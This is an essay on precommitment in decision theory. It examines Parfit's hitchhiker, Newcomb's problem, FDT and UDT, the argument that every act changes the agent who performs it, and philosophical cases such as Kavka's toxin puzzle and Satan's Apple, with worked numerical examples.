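# Self-modification through action: can an agent changed by its own acts keep its precommitments?

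## Precommitment and the assumption of a fixed decision procedure

A precommitment is a step an agent takes now to secure a later act that it might not otherwise choose. The agent may be a person, a government or a computer program. Thomas Schelling and Robert Strotz brought the idea into economics in separate articles in 1956. Schelling wrote about bargaining, where a negotiator can make a threat or an offer more believable by giving up the power to concede. Strotz wrote about a consumer who makes a plan, expects to abandon it, and wants to impose it on a later self.

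Precommitment has since become a test case in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims. According to some recent theories, a rational agent keeps its commitments without outside help because one unchanging procedure produces all its decisions. Critics of the assumption that this procedure is fixed hold that every act changes the agent who performs it.

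### Three ways to bind a later choice

An agent can precommit by removing an option. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering his ship to ruin, and a general can burn the bridges behind his army so that it can't retreat. An agent can also leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. A smoker who tells her friends she is quitting will lose some of their respect if she smokes again. Finally, an agent can simply be disposed to do what it undertook to do, even though nothing outside it prevents or punishes a change of course.

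These methods depend to different degrees on what the agent is like later. The ropes hold Ulysses no matter what he wants once he hears the singing. The smoker's penalty works only while she still cares what her friends think. A disposition works only while the agent still has it, which makes it easy to maintain but also the method most vulnerable to changes in the agent.

Strictly, a disposition counts as a precommitment only if the agent did something to acquire or keep it. Parfit (1984) notes in *Reasons and Persons* that people can change their motives in predictable ways by forming habits, changing their work or home, reading certain books or having children. This is also a reason for worry, because people do most of these things for other purposes and their motives may change anyway.

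### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of a commitment that rests on disposition alone also comes from Parfit. A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward, payable once they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward will be worse for him than keeping it, so he knows that he will keep it. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

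Deciding there and then to keep his promise would save the traveller, but Parfit argues that he can't do it, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make the decision sincerely, the traveller would have to believe that he is sometimes self-denying, and Parfit stipulates that he would believe this only if it were true, so he needs to be trustworthy already.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version of the case in which the driver asks for $1,000 from a cash machine in town, detects lies with 99% accuracy, and cannot enforce the deal. Death in the desert is equivalent to a loss of $1,000,000. Suppose that the driver is equally accurate for honest and dishonest promises. A traveller who would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100 and is misjudged and left behind once, for an expected loss of $10,990. A traveller who promises but would not pay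 fools her once in 100 times, for an expected loss of $990,000. At these stakes, even a driver who judged correctly 51 times in 100 would make the paying disposition worth having. This supports Yudkowsky's remark in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that a driver with a fair ability to read faces is enough to make the problem a serious one.

So the traveller does better by being the kind of person who pays. That does not settle whether paying is rational once the traveller is safe. On the self-interest theory that Parfit examines, it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy even though each act of keeping a promise against one's own interest remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this split, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as though one had precommitted. They add that binding oneself by other means takes foresight and can use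 up resources.

### Four theories on the same case

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their effects. When the traveller stands at the cash machine, nothing he does can undo the rescue. Paying would only lose him $1,000, so he refuses. In the desert he can foresee this refusal, and the driver sees it in his face.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had performed. A traveller who has reached town already knows he survived. Paying would give him no further evidence of that and would leave him $1,000 poorer, so he too would refuse. A driver who predicts this will leave him in the desert.

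The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Under CDT the agent takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Under EDT the agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box contains the $1,000,000.

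Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow from each possible output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the same function, so the prediction varies with the output. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's judgment serves as the prediction, so the traveller associates refusing to pay with being left to die, and he pays.

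Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule of doing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. It grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a complete rule that maps everything it has observed and remembers to its next action. The best policy for the traveller includes "on seeing that I am in town, pay", and arriving in town gives him no reason to recalculate. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make.

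Many philosophers object to the last two theories because they think a policy can be profitable to have without making the acts it requires rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem even when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before choosing. It grants that agents who take both mostly leave with $1,000, while those who irrationally leave the $1,000 behind mostly leave rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor penalises agents only for the act they are going to choose, which is up to them. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that the traveller who pays survives.

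### Where fixity enters

FDT's reasoning depends on the agent's decision function staying the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Given 6288 + 1048, both must show 7336, though neither affects the other. They write that an FDT agent doesn't imagine that its decision function could return one output today and another tomorrow on the same input, just as it doesn't imagine that the sum could change from one week to the next.

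As a claim about functions, this is beyond dispute, but mathematics cannot establish whether a given person or machine computes the same function from one day to the next. Suppose that something on the drive into town changes how the traveller makes decisions. The function he computes at the cash machine is then different from the one the driver relied on when she read his face. If she did not foresee the change, her forecast no longer depends on what he now decides, and his FDT reason for paying weakens or disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect models and partly random agents, and hold that these weaken the link between prediction and act without removing it. A small change in the agent might be tolerable on similar grounds, but a large one would not be.

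UDT holds more things constant. In Dai's original set-up the agent is a program with source code S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Its preferences are part of S, in the form of a utility function: a rule that gives each possible history of the world a number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a later version in which the agent evaluates whole policies. Before receiving any input, the agent computes for every policy f

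EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, and from then on only looks up what that policy prescribes for the input at hand. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers its chosen policy never needs to do the calculation again.

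An agent that chooses its acts one at a time, instead of choosing a whole policy, can fail to coordinate with itself. In the Alignment Forum entry's example, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent following Dai's first version may choose $10, depending on what it expects of itself in the other case. An agent that chooses a whole policy always takes the $20.

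Counterfactual mugging, another of Dai's examples, shows the effect of using a single fixed set of probabilities. An agent with $100 faces a fair coin. On heads, a reliable predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money on heads. Judged before the flip, and with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, against $100 for a policy of refusing. A UDT agent therefore pays even after it has seen heads, when paying can no longer gain it anything. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends the example by having the predictor return a week later and make the same request based on the same coin flip. The agent remembers the result but still uses 50-50 odds, so the case for paying is as good as it was before. Some researchers find this too rigid. The Alignment Forum's page on *Open-Minded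 Updatelessness* describes a proposal that lets some of the probabilities change without the agent updating fully on what it observes.

An agent that approves of its own policy has no motive to change it, and researchers call the resulting persistence tiling. But lacking a motive does little to prevent changes that are side effects of actions the agent takes for other reasons.

### Memory, disposition, policy and values

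The claim that experience changes people could mean at least four things, with quite different consequences for a commitment.

FDT and UDT both allow for changes in memory. In Dai's notation, memory is part of the input X. The traveller who reaches town remembers a car ride that he did not remember in the desert, and his policy covers that change. But if he has forgotten the driver, he may fail to pay even though his policy is intact, because he is applying it to the wrong input.

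A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as keeping promises even when breaking them would benefit the agent. It is the part of the agent's policy that covers those situations. If the traveller loses this disposition, his policy has changed, even if he would act exactly as before in every other situation.

Values are the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes, and they can stay fixed while policies differ. A CDT traveller and a UDT traveller may care equally about their lives and their money, yet only the UDT traveller pays. A change of values also need not break a particular commitment. A traveller who grows fond of the driver on the way will be happy to pay her. But one who comes to care only about money will quite possibly adopt a new policy too, and may not pay.

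A broken commitment does not prove that any of these has changed. The CDT traveller had the same values and policy in the desert as he has in town, and the policy was always to refuse. He lacked a policy that he could endorse in both places. The Alignment Forum entry calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent offered the chance to commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a sharper example. A CDT agent is about to meet an exact copy of itself in a game that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, though a player who defects alone gets more than 2. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate. If the agent misses that chance and gets another after the copying, its preferences are the same, but CDT recommends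 against the rewrite because the copy's choice is by then causally separate.

FDT and UDT remedy dynamic inconsistency. They were not designed for an agent whose policy or values change before the commitment falls due.

A defender of fixed source code can try to treat every such change as a change in memory. If a month of handling large sums makes the traveller greedy, then perhaps his policy was always to refuse after a month of handling large sums. That description is accurate for a program whose code never changes while its log of past events grows. It is much less convincing when the experience alters the procedure that reads the log. One can always define a larger function that takes the old procedure and everything that happened to it and returns the new procedure. But the agent who made the commitment did not choose that function as the best available, and the case for trusting a UDT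 agent rests on its having chosen its policy in that way.

The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the reason to follow through as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory proper. A traveller who pays because of this needs to regard the person who made the promise as himself, or at least as someone whose promises he has reason to keep. A large enough change in his values could put that in doubt.

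Can an agent keep a precommitment if its own acts have changed its policy or its values in the meantime?

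## The argument that every act changes the agent

The case for answering no comes mainly from three posts that a blogger writing as alkjash published on the online forum LessWrong in early 2018. The last, *TDT for Humans*, combines two ideas from the earlier posts. One, which alkjash calls the Solitaire Principle, is that it is useful to think of a person as a loose coalition of many agents. The other, jokingly called "magic brain juice", is that everything a person does also changes their brain.

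Alkjash criticizes timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. Alkjash turns this into an everyday rule that whenever you decide something, you precommit to deciding the same way in all similar situations from then on. Under this rule, a dieter tempted by one more fry should weigh all the extra fries that a person who gives in to such temptations will eat. If the dieter had an unchanging decision procedure, they could lose 100 pounds by making a single decision.

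### From brain changes to bad advice

Alkjash does not set out the argument against applying this rule to people in numbered steps, but it can take the following form:

1. Every thought and experience alters the brain.
2. Acts therefore change how a person will act later. Doing something once makes it easier to do again.
3. Some of these changes reach the person's values, in ways that the person neither intends nor can easily foresee.
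4. Nobody can prevent this by reserving the power of self-modification for one part of the mind, because all mental activity has the same side effect.
5. Deciding once for all similar situations works only if the same procedure will be making the decision in those situations.
6. So reasoning as if one had "updateless source code" misleads humans. They will find the theory harder to apply than they expect, and trying may have serious side effects.

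Alkjash makes the point about reserving the power of self-modification in reply to another LessWrong writer, who described the self as the only process in the brain with "write access". In this view, every other process treats the brain as a static algorithm and plans around it. Alkjash doubts that biology allows such a division.

The Solitaire Principle raises a separate difficulty. In *TDT for Humans*, alkjash places people about halfway between a single program and a confederation of "spirits", each serving a need such as hunger, friendship or justice. Only one or two spirits are in charge at any time, and they differ in what they know and want, so the one that makes a commitment can't make it on behalf of the others. Having several spirits is compatible with fixed source code, since a program can have several subroutines and an unchanging rule for switching between them. The principle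 bears on self-modification because acts can shift the balance of power among the spirits. In alkjash's simplified model, the more time a part spends in control, the more it grows.

### Habit, identity and exposure

Habit is the most familiar of the mechanisms that alkjash describes. Neural pathways grow stronger with use and decay without it. The Ten Percent Shift, a thought experiment, illustrates this with rough numbers: the first gym visit takes 100 units of willpower, the second 90, the third 80, and so on until visits take none. The first ten visits take 550 units in total, which alkjash rounds to 500.

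These figures assume that the effort falls by the same ten units every time. If each visit were instead 10% easier than the last, the first ten would take about 651 units, the eleventh would still take about 35, and every later visit would take some effort. Alkjash says that the exact number is irrelevant, which is fair for someone who only needs encouragement to start exercising. How the effort declines matters more for a commitment, because a habit that takes no effort will keep going without further resolve, whereas one that always takes some can still fail on a bad day. One reader thought that 1% was closer to their own experience than 10%, and another gave up daily yoga out of boredom once it had become easy.

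People also become attached to an identity. A reader of *TDT for Humans* reported that going more than a day or so without exercise now takes willpower, as exercising used to. The same process can work against a commitment. Another reader described people who miss one session, conclude that they are the kind of person who doesn't go to the gym, and then find it even harder to go. The effect depends on how someone interprets the act, so two people can miss the same session and be affected differently. TDT-style advice can therefore do damage, because someone who believes that each choice settles all similar ones will take a single lapse as very bad news. The second reader suggested a weaker claim, that deciding something today makes the same decision more likely in future.

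The last mechanism is exposure. Therapists use the fact that people can often get over a fear by repeatedly and voluntarily confronting it. Alkjash argues that every voluntary decision also weakens whatever aversion the person had to making it, including aversions the person would rather keep. Someone who tells a few convenient lies may become less reluctant to lie. But a commenter pointed out that an act with a sharply bad result can make a person less likely to repeat it. If everyone finds out about the lies, the liar may become scrupulous. The direction of the change therefore depends on the result of the act as well as the act itself, which makes the change harder to predict.

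These are everyday observations, and only studies of people can show how large the effects are. But the observations are plausible enough that a theory of commitment should account for them.

### Three readings of the claim

"Every act changes the agent" could be a claim about memory, dispositions or values. Alkjash's post on the Solitaire Principle helps to separate these with thought experiments in which a person who wants to write a novel counts as 365 agents, one for each day of the year.

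In one example, each day of the year has its own agent. The agent of New Year's Day is inspired to write the first page of a novel, but the other 364 agents don't know about it, so none of them continues it. This is a failure of memory that a written note could fix. If acts changed only what the agent remembers, the argument would not count against fixed source code, because a UDT agent's policy already covers changes in memory.

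In another case, the New Year's agent has "Write Novel" tattooed on his arm. The later agents all know about the plan, but the motivation has not survived. None of them is excited about it, and again only one page exists at the end of the year.

A third agent meditates for an hour before writing her page. Each time she does this, the chance that a later agent will repeat it on a given day rises by ten percentage points. The first repetition takes ten days on average, the next takes five, the next a little over three, and by about day 30 repetition is certain. She finishes the novel, but she also spends 335 hours on a meditation that no longer serves any purpose, because her disposition to meditate has outlasted her reason for acquiring it. If acts change dispositions in this way, a person deciding what to do today also has to consider how the act will influence what they do later. The case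 is generous, though, in assuming that missing a day doesn't make the ritual less likely. If it did, she might never have reached certainty.

The most serious claim is that acts change an agent's values. Alkjash writes that when people play a game repeatedly, their choices in each round alter their utility functions as well as their scores. If so, an agent may later judge its commitment by a different standard from the one it used when making it. However, most of the examples don't clearly show a change in values. When a trip to the gym comes to take 90 units of willpower instead of 100, the person may care about their health exactly as much as before. Acquired tastes are a better example, although one could say that a person who learns to like olives has valued enjoyable food all along. The strongest candidate is the erosion of an aversion that expressed a moral conviction, such as a reluctance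 to lie.

One way to distinguish a change of disposition from a change of values is to ask what the person would think of being stopped from acting on the change. Someone who has lost the habit of exercising but still values it might be grateful to a friend who dragged them to the gym, while someone who no longer sees any point in exercise would be annoyed.

### A promise that changes the promiser

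In an invented example of a changing disposition, an agent keeps costly promises with probability d, currently 0.6. Keeping a promise raises d to d + 0.2(1 − d), which is 0.68, and breaking one lowers it to 0.8d, which is 0.48. Today the agent has made a small promise that would cost 5 to keep. Tomorrow a driver who can read the agent's character will offer it a ride worth 100 for a fare of 10, payable on arrival, but only if d is at least 0.5.

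Suppose first that the agent ignores the effect of today's act on d. It expects to get the ride whether or not it keeps the small promise, and to pay the fare with probability 0.6, for an average fare of 6. Breaking the promise is worth 100 − 6 = 94, and keeping it is worth 5 less, or 89.

Now suppose the agent counts the change. If it keeps the promise, d rises to 0.68, so it gets the ride, pays an average fare of 6.8 and has spent 5 today. That leaves 88.2. If it breaks the promise, d falls to 0.48, the driver refuses, and it gets nothing.

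| Today's act | Treating d as fixed | Counting the change in d |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 89 | 88.2 |
| Break the promise | 94 | 0 |

It is odd for an agent to choose whether to keep a promise if it also keeps promises with a fixed probability. The example makes sense if the agent deliberates today and acts on its standing disposition tomorrow. People seem to live like this much of the time. One commenter on *TDT for Humans* observed that dieters make a conscious decision only a small fraction of the times they eat.

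Even when the change is counted, keeping one's word is not always the better choice. If the driver accepted anyone with d of at least 0.45, the agent could break its promise, still get the ride and pay the fare less often, for an expected 95.2. An agent that started at 0.7 could break one promise and still get a ride from the original driver, because d would fall only to 0.56. After a second broken promise, d would be about 0.45 and that driver would refuse.

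The long run is more troubling. If the agent stopped deliberating and left every promise to chance, d would stay at 0.6 on average, since 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.6. But no single agent would remain at 0.6. Each kept promise makes the next one more likely to be kept, and each broken promise makes it less likely, so middling values of d are temporary and d ends up close to either 1 or 0. Because the average stays at 0.6, the agent has a 60% chance of eventually keeping almost every promise and a 40% chance of eventually breaking almost every one.

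### Folding the change into a fixed policy

A defender of fixed source code can accept all of this, because the rule by which d changes stays the same. The value of d depends only on where it started and on which promises the agent has kept so far. After keeping one promise, the agent keeps the next with probability 0.68. After keeping one and then breaking one, the probability is 0.544, and after breaking one and then keeping one, it is 0.584. A list of these probabilities for every possible history is a single randomized policy, which the agent follows from beginning to end.

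On this view, the agent that chose to break its promise made an ordinary factual mistake by overlooking a consequence of its act. Correcting this mistake requires no new decision theory. Breaking the promise lowers d, which causes the driver to refuse, so even a CDT agent that knew the facts would keep its word today. UDT can accommodate the change too, because the histories that a UDT agent ranks can include the state of its own brain. The agent must compare only policies it can carry out. Breaking the promise today and paying the driver without fail tomorrow is not such a policy, because tomorrow's behaviour will depend on d.

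The writer whose idea of "write access" alkjash had criticised gave a similar answer. This writer said that an accurate simulation of one's own future obviously includes the everyday self-modification that comes with acting, and that the important question is whether one endorses the person the simulation predicts.

The case for trusting a UDT agent rested on its having chosen its policy. An agent that knows how its acts change its character can also choose the best plan available to it, even though nobody chose the rule by which d changes. In the same way, an agent can choose the best plan that the laws of physics permit without having chosen those laws.

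I think this reply, in the defender's mouth, defeats the general conclusion that fixed-code reasoning misleads humans.

Such reasoning misleads only people who ignore how their acts change them. Alkjash's own remedies support this. *TDT for Humans* advises readers to practise predicting their own behaviour, and to act as if each decision earned 10% of the value of making it indefinitely. After ten such decisions, a person will have decided the same way in many different moods, and most of the "spirits" will have had to agree. Someone who follows this advice treats self-modification as a consequence to predict and use.

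### Is self-modification a special kind of act?

Participants in an older LessWrong discussion argued about whether changing oneself differs in kind from other acts. One claimed that any mathematical result about self-modification would apply to all acts, and asked what distinguishes modifying oneself from making a toaster.

An opponent answered with a proposed theorem about action-determined problems, which consist of a list of options, each leading to particular outcomes with particular probabilities. The opponent claimed that an ideal CDT agent that expects only such problems will never choose to modify itself, but will certainly choose to do other things. That would make self-modification a distinct category. Parfit's hitchhiker falls outside the theorem because the driver responds to the traveller's disposition as well as to his acts.

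The sceptic replied with a counterexample. An agent in North America needs to respond quickly to events in China. It can press a button that destroys it and activates another agent already in China, whose utility function only roughly matches its own. If speed matters enough, it is rational for the agent to press the button and so replace itself with one that has different values. The opponent saw two ways to describe this. If the agent in China is only a predicted effect of pressing the button, the problem is action-determined but involves no self-modification. If it is an agent in its own right, there is self-modification, but the problem is no longer action-determined.

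The sceptic and the opponent eventually agreed that one can define self-modification in a mathematical model, for example by asking whether an agent would let some other agent face a problem in its place. They had no rigorous definition of it for agents in the real world, and both accepted this. The sceptic wanted to drop the concept. The opponent wanted to keep it, because someone who builds a machine to make paperclips has good reason to worry that it will turn itself into a machine that makes staples.

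The sceptic is right that an agent deciding whether to act can weigh a weaker character in the same way as any other effect, such as a toaster. But changes to the agent matter for precommitment in a way that other effects don't, because the changed agent will interpret the commitment and decide whether to honour it.

The proposed definition also misses most of what worries alkjash, because it fits only an agent that deliberately considers a replacement. In the promise example, the agent would let a version of itself with d at exactly 0.5 meet the driver, since the driver will accept a passenger that honest but no less. But people who skip the gym or tell a lie change as a side effect of what they do, often without noticing.

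### Changes the agent cannot foresee

To build the change into a policy, the agent must predict it, but ordinary uncertainty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the promise-breaker doesn't know whether d will fall to 0.48 or only to 0.54, at which the driver would still offer the ride. Breaking the promise is worth 94.6 if d falls only to 0.54, and keeping it is worth 88.2, so the agent should keep it if the probability of d falling to 0.48 is about 7% or more.

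Changes that the agent has not thought of are harder to deal with. Alkjash describes running out of comedies on a 13-hour flight, watching a full season of *Game of Thrones*, and spending the next day in an unusually vicious mood. Some policy from histories to acts specifies what alkjash does after watching the season, but knowing that such a policy exists doesn't help a passenger choose what to watch.

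Changes in attention are even harder to anticipate. A commitment to act the same way in similar situations depends on recognising which situations are similar. Alkjash reports that reading an article can make situations that once seemed alike look entirely different. Someone changed in this way might break a commitment while believing it didn't apply.

Unforeseen consequences are a problem for every theory of choice, as a defender could point out, but mistakes about oneself do a particular kind of harm to commitments. A traveller who is wrong about the weather can still make a sincere and reliable promise, but one who is wrong about how the journey will change him may make a promise he is not in a position to give. If the driver knows him better than he knows himself, she will leave him behind despite his sincerity, and if she is equally mistaken, he may get the ride and then fail to pay.

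When people predict their own behavior, the prediction can also change what they do, so a useful prediction has to remain accurate after they know it. One of alkjash's readers reported that exercise plans tend to collapse around the tenth visit. Someone who expects this might arrange to meet a friend at the gym that day, or might use the prediction as an excuse to stay home.

The less an agent knows about how it will change, the more it needs external constraints, like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, in addition to its own disposition to keep its precommitments.

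### Changes in the standard of evaluation

An act that changes the agent's values raises a difficulty even when prediction is perfect. In another LessWrong thought experiment, the mother of an agent that can rewrite itself offers to pay for lunch if it will make itself repulsed by eating animals. She can tell whether it has really done so. The agent compares the two futures by its present values and decides that a free lunch isn't worth giving up meat, though it might have been glad afterward if it had accepted.

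The agent in this case can easily rank futures in which its values differ, and it can also care about its values directly. The writer who proposed the example would not want to want to kill people, even if God promised to prevent any attempt. A defender of fixed policies can therefore extend the reply to changes of value. On this view, the agent predicts what its later self will want and what it will do as a result, then judges the whole history by its current values.

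In a variation on the promise example, an agent places a value of 8 on keeping its word. Keeping today's promise means giving up 10, and keeping tomorrow's means giving up 5. If the agent breaks today's promise, the value it places on keeping its word will drop to 4. It will then break tomorrow's promise too, because 4 is less than 5.

The agent would most like, by its present values, to break the harder promise and keep the easier one, for a total of 3. It can't rely on itself to do this, because breaking the first would remove its motive for keeping the second. Keeping both is worth (8 − 10) + (8 − 5) = 1 and breaking both is worth 0, so an agent that foresees the change will keep both.

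But suppose the agent has already broken the first promise. By its new values, keeping both promises would have been worth (4 − 10) + (4 − 5) = −7, so it has no regrets. It remembers everything, made no error of prediction, and can follow the earlier calculation, but it now ranks the results differently. Tom Everitt and his co-authors have since formalized the choice between present and future standards in a model of agents that can modify themselves.

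The defender can insist that a rational agent always acts on the values it has at the time. That principle explains why the earlier agent should guard against the change, but it also implies that the later agent should break the second promise. A single policy still describes both agents, but there is no policy that both would choose. UDT's instruction to do what one would have wanted to commit to is ambiguous here, because "one" could mean the agent with the old values or the agent with the new ones.

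If the later agent still has a reason to keep the promise, that reason would have to come from the fact that the agent promised, or from its relation to the earlier agent who did, and not from how the later agent now ranks the outcomes.

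## Philosophical cases: can a past resolution bind a changed agent?

Philosophers have long disputed whether a past decision can give an agent this kind of reason. Part of the dispute goes back to Strotz's 1956 article on consumers' plans.

### Planning around a change of mind

Strotz's consumer gives extra weight to the near future, so a plan to start saving next month looks good now and bad once next month arrives. Unless he realises this, he keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz thought that a consumer who does realise it can either precommit or make only plans he will carry out.

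*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes there. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 4, and a relapse −20. She could also take disulfiram, a drug that makes even a little alcohol unpleasant, but this would reduce the value of her evening by 2.

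If she ignores the coming change, she goes to the bar expecting 10 and gets −20. If she foresees it, she can take the drug and go, or she can stay at home. The philosopher Edward McClennen added another possibility, the resolute chooser, who goes to the bar with a plan not to drink and follows it because she adopted it.

| How she plans | Result | What she needs from her later self |
|---|---|---|
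| Ignores the change | −20 | The same wishes as now, which she won't have |
| Takes the drug | 8 | A continuing dislike of being ill |
| Stays at home | 4 | No cooperation, since she never meets the temptation |
| Resolves not to drink | 10 | Willingness to follow a plan because she made it |

Resolute choice gives the best result but requires the most of the agent. The resolute chooser may badly want a drink when she reaches the bar and can still keep her resolution, as long as she cares about following her plans. The drug penalises drinking, so it works even if she has stopped caring about them. Commitment contracts, in which people stake money on their own behaviour, rely on the same kind of penalty, and researchers have tested them in the field.

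### The gambler's memory

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre to ask why the resolute chooser's later self should care that she made a plan. A gambler has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he next has the chance, he remembers the resolution clearly but realises that the memory does nothing to stop him. His trouble is that the resolution is only a past event, and he still has to decide what to do now. Ferrero stresses that the gambler isn't weak-willed.

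If someone can bind herself by an act of will, she can release herself the same way. Immanuel Kant noticed that a person could always release himself from a self-imposed obligation, and McClennen acknowledged that being resolute seems to leave this possibility open.

Ferrero imagines a philosopher who wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point about intentional action, and compares three ways she might make herself do it. She could take a pill that will give her convulsions near the inkpot, so that the ink spills without her choosing it. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill it, so that she chooses to spill it, but for a reason unrelated to the lecture. Or she could decide today to spill the ink, and do so tomorrow because it is still the best way to make her point.

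Ferrero reserves the word "precommitment" for arrangements like the hired killer, and calls them manipulative because they change the incentives instead of relying on the original reasons. He is interested only in what a simple decision contributes. Some philosophers think deciding gives the later self a new reason, because people want to be steadfast or want their predictions about themselves to come true. Ferrero insists that such theories must explain where the reason comes from, since a decision can't create one out of nothing. Caring about steadfastness or self-knowledge could be the source, but an agent who no longer cared about either would lose the reason too.

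Ferrero's own answer is that people rely on their reasons staying the same over time. If the lecturer's reasons for spilling the ink will be as good tomorrow as they are today, she can trust her memory of having worked everything out instead of doing it again. The gambler's memory is likewise evidence that he once thought the matter through, but if his values have changed since then, it is evidence about what a person with different values had reason to do. On this account, a resolution saves an unchanged agent from having to deliberate again, but has little authority over a changed one.

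### Kavka's toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows that the problem arises even when the agent doesn't change. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. In Spohn's version, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, a scientist uses a brain-reading machine to check whether the intention is real.

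Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you realize this tonight, you expect not to drink, so it is hard to see how you could intend to. Parfit's traveller faces much the same obstacle, except that the driver wants him to pay, whereas the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink.

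Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because they intend what they see reason to do, and a reward for intending to do something gives them no reason to do it. Gauthier and McClennen tried to show that drinking the toxin can be rational, and Mele (1996) criticises their attempts in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was best for the agent to adopt. Being disposed to drink the toxin earns a million dollars, so adopting that disposition is rational, and so is drinking the toxin, which follows from it. In 1994 Gauthier narrowed this view, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so still leaves it better off than if it had never made the plan. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, because the million dollars is worth more to them than avoiding a day of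 illness. A country that threatens retaliation, is attacked anyway and then retaliates would fail it.

Gauthier's narrower test works well for an agent with stable values, but it depends on a standard of what counts as better off. Suppose you come to despise wealth overnight. You have gained from the plan by the values you held at midnight, but by your values that afternoon, you have gained nothing and are about to be ill. The test then gives two answers, and you have no obvious reason to prefer the one based on your earlier values.

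Michael Bratman, who treats people as planning agents in his work on intention, held that plans are useful because they settle questions. People who reopened every decision would find it hard to organise their lives or coordinate with others, so it is rational to have habits of not reconsidering. But he also wrote that sticking rigidly to a plan is often foolish when relevant new information comes in. He agreed with Kavka that a rational person would not drink the toxin.

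Bratman treated temptation differently from the toxin case, in which a person who doesn't drink the toxin expects no regret. Someone who planned to stop after one glass of wine, and now wants a second, can expect to regret it tomorrow if she drinks it. Bratman argued that this expected regret helps make it rational to keep to the plan.

The drinker's wishes shift for an evening and then change back, so she will soon judge the evening by the standard she used when she made the plan. An agent whose values have changed permanently won't return to its old standard. The agent that broke a promise and came to care half as much about keeping its word will never regret breaking the next promise, so Bratman's argument gives it no reason to keep that promise.

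Spohn argues that an agent can collect the money. On his account, being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, and even excludes the thought that one might. A decision this strong, made before midnight, causes both the machine's verdict and the next day's drinking. An agent making such a decision should therefore decide to drink, even under causal decision theory, because the money outweighs the illness. The next day, the agent drinks without thinking about it any further.

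Whether anyone can decide in this way is a psychological question. As one reader on LessWrong pointed out, a computer program needs only a stored record of its decision and an instruction to follow whatever the record contains. Sartre's gambler has a record of his decision, but nothing guarantees that he will follow it.

### The Binding Principle

The fault may lie in the agent's powers rather than its reasoning. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004, using a case called Satan's Apple, which Meacham retells. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes by going faster and faster. Eating a piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10.

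Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with a utility of −9, as she knew from the start she would. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and keep her home.

According to Arntzenius and his co-authors, Eve's reasoning is sound, and the case shows only that she would benefit from being able to bind herself. Meacham generalizes this as the Binding Principle: if a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

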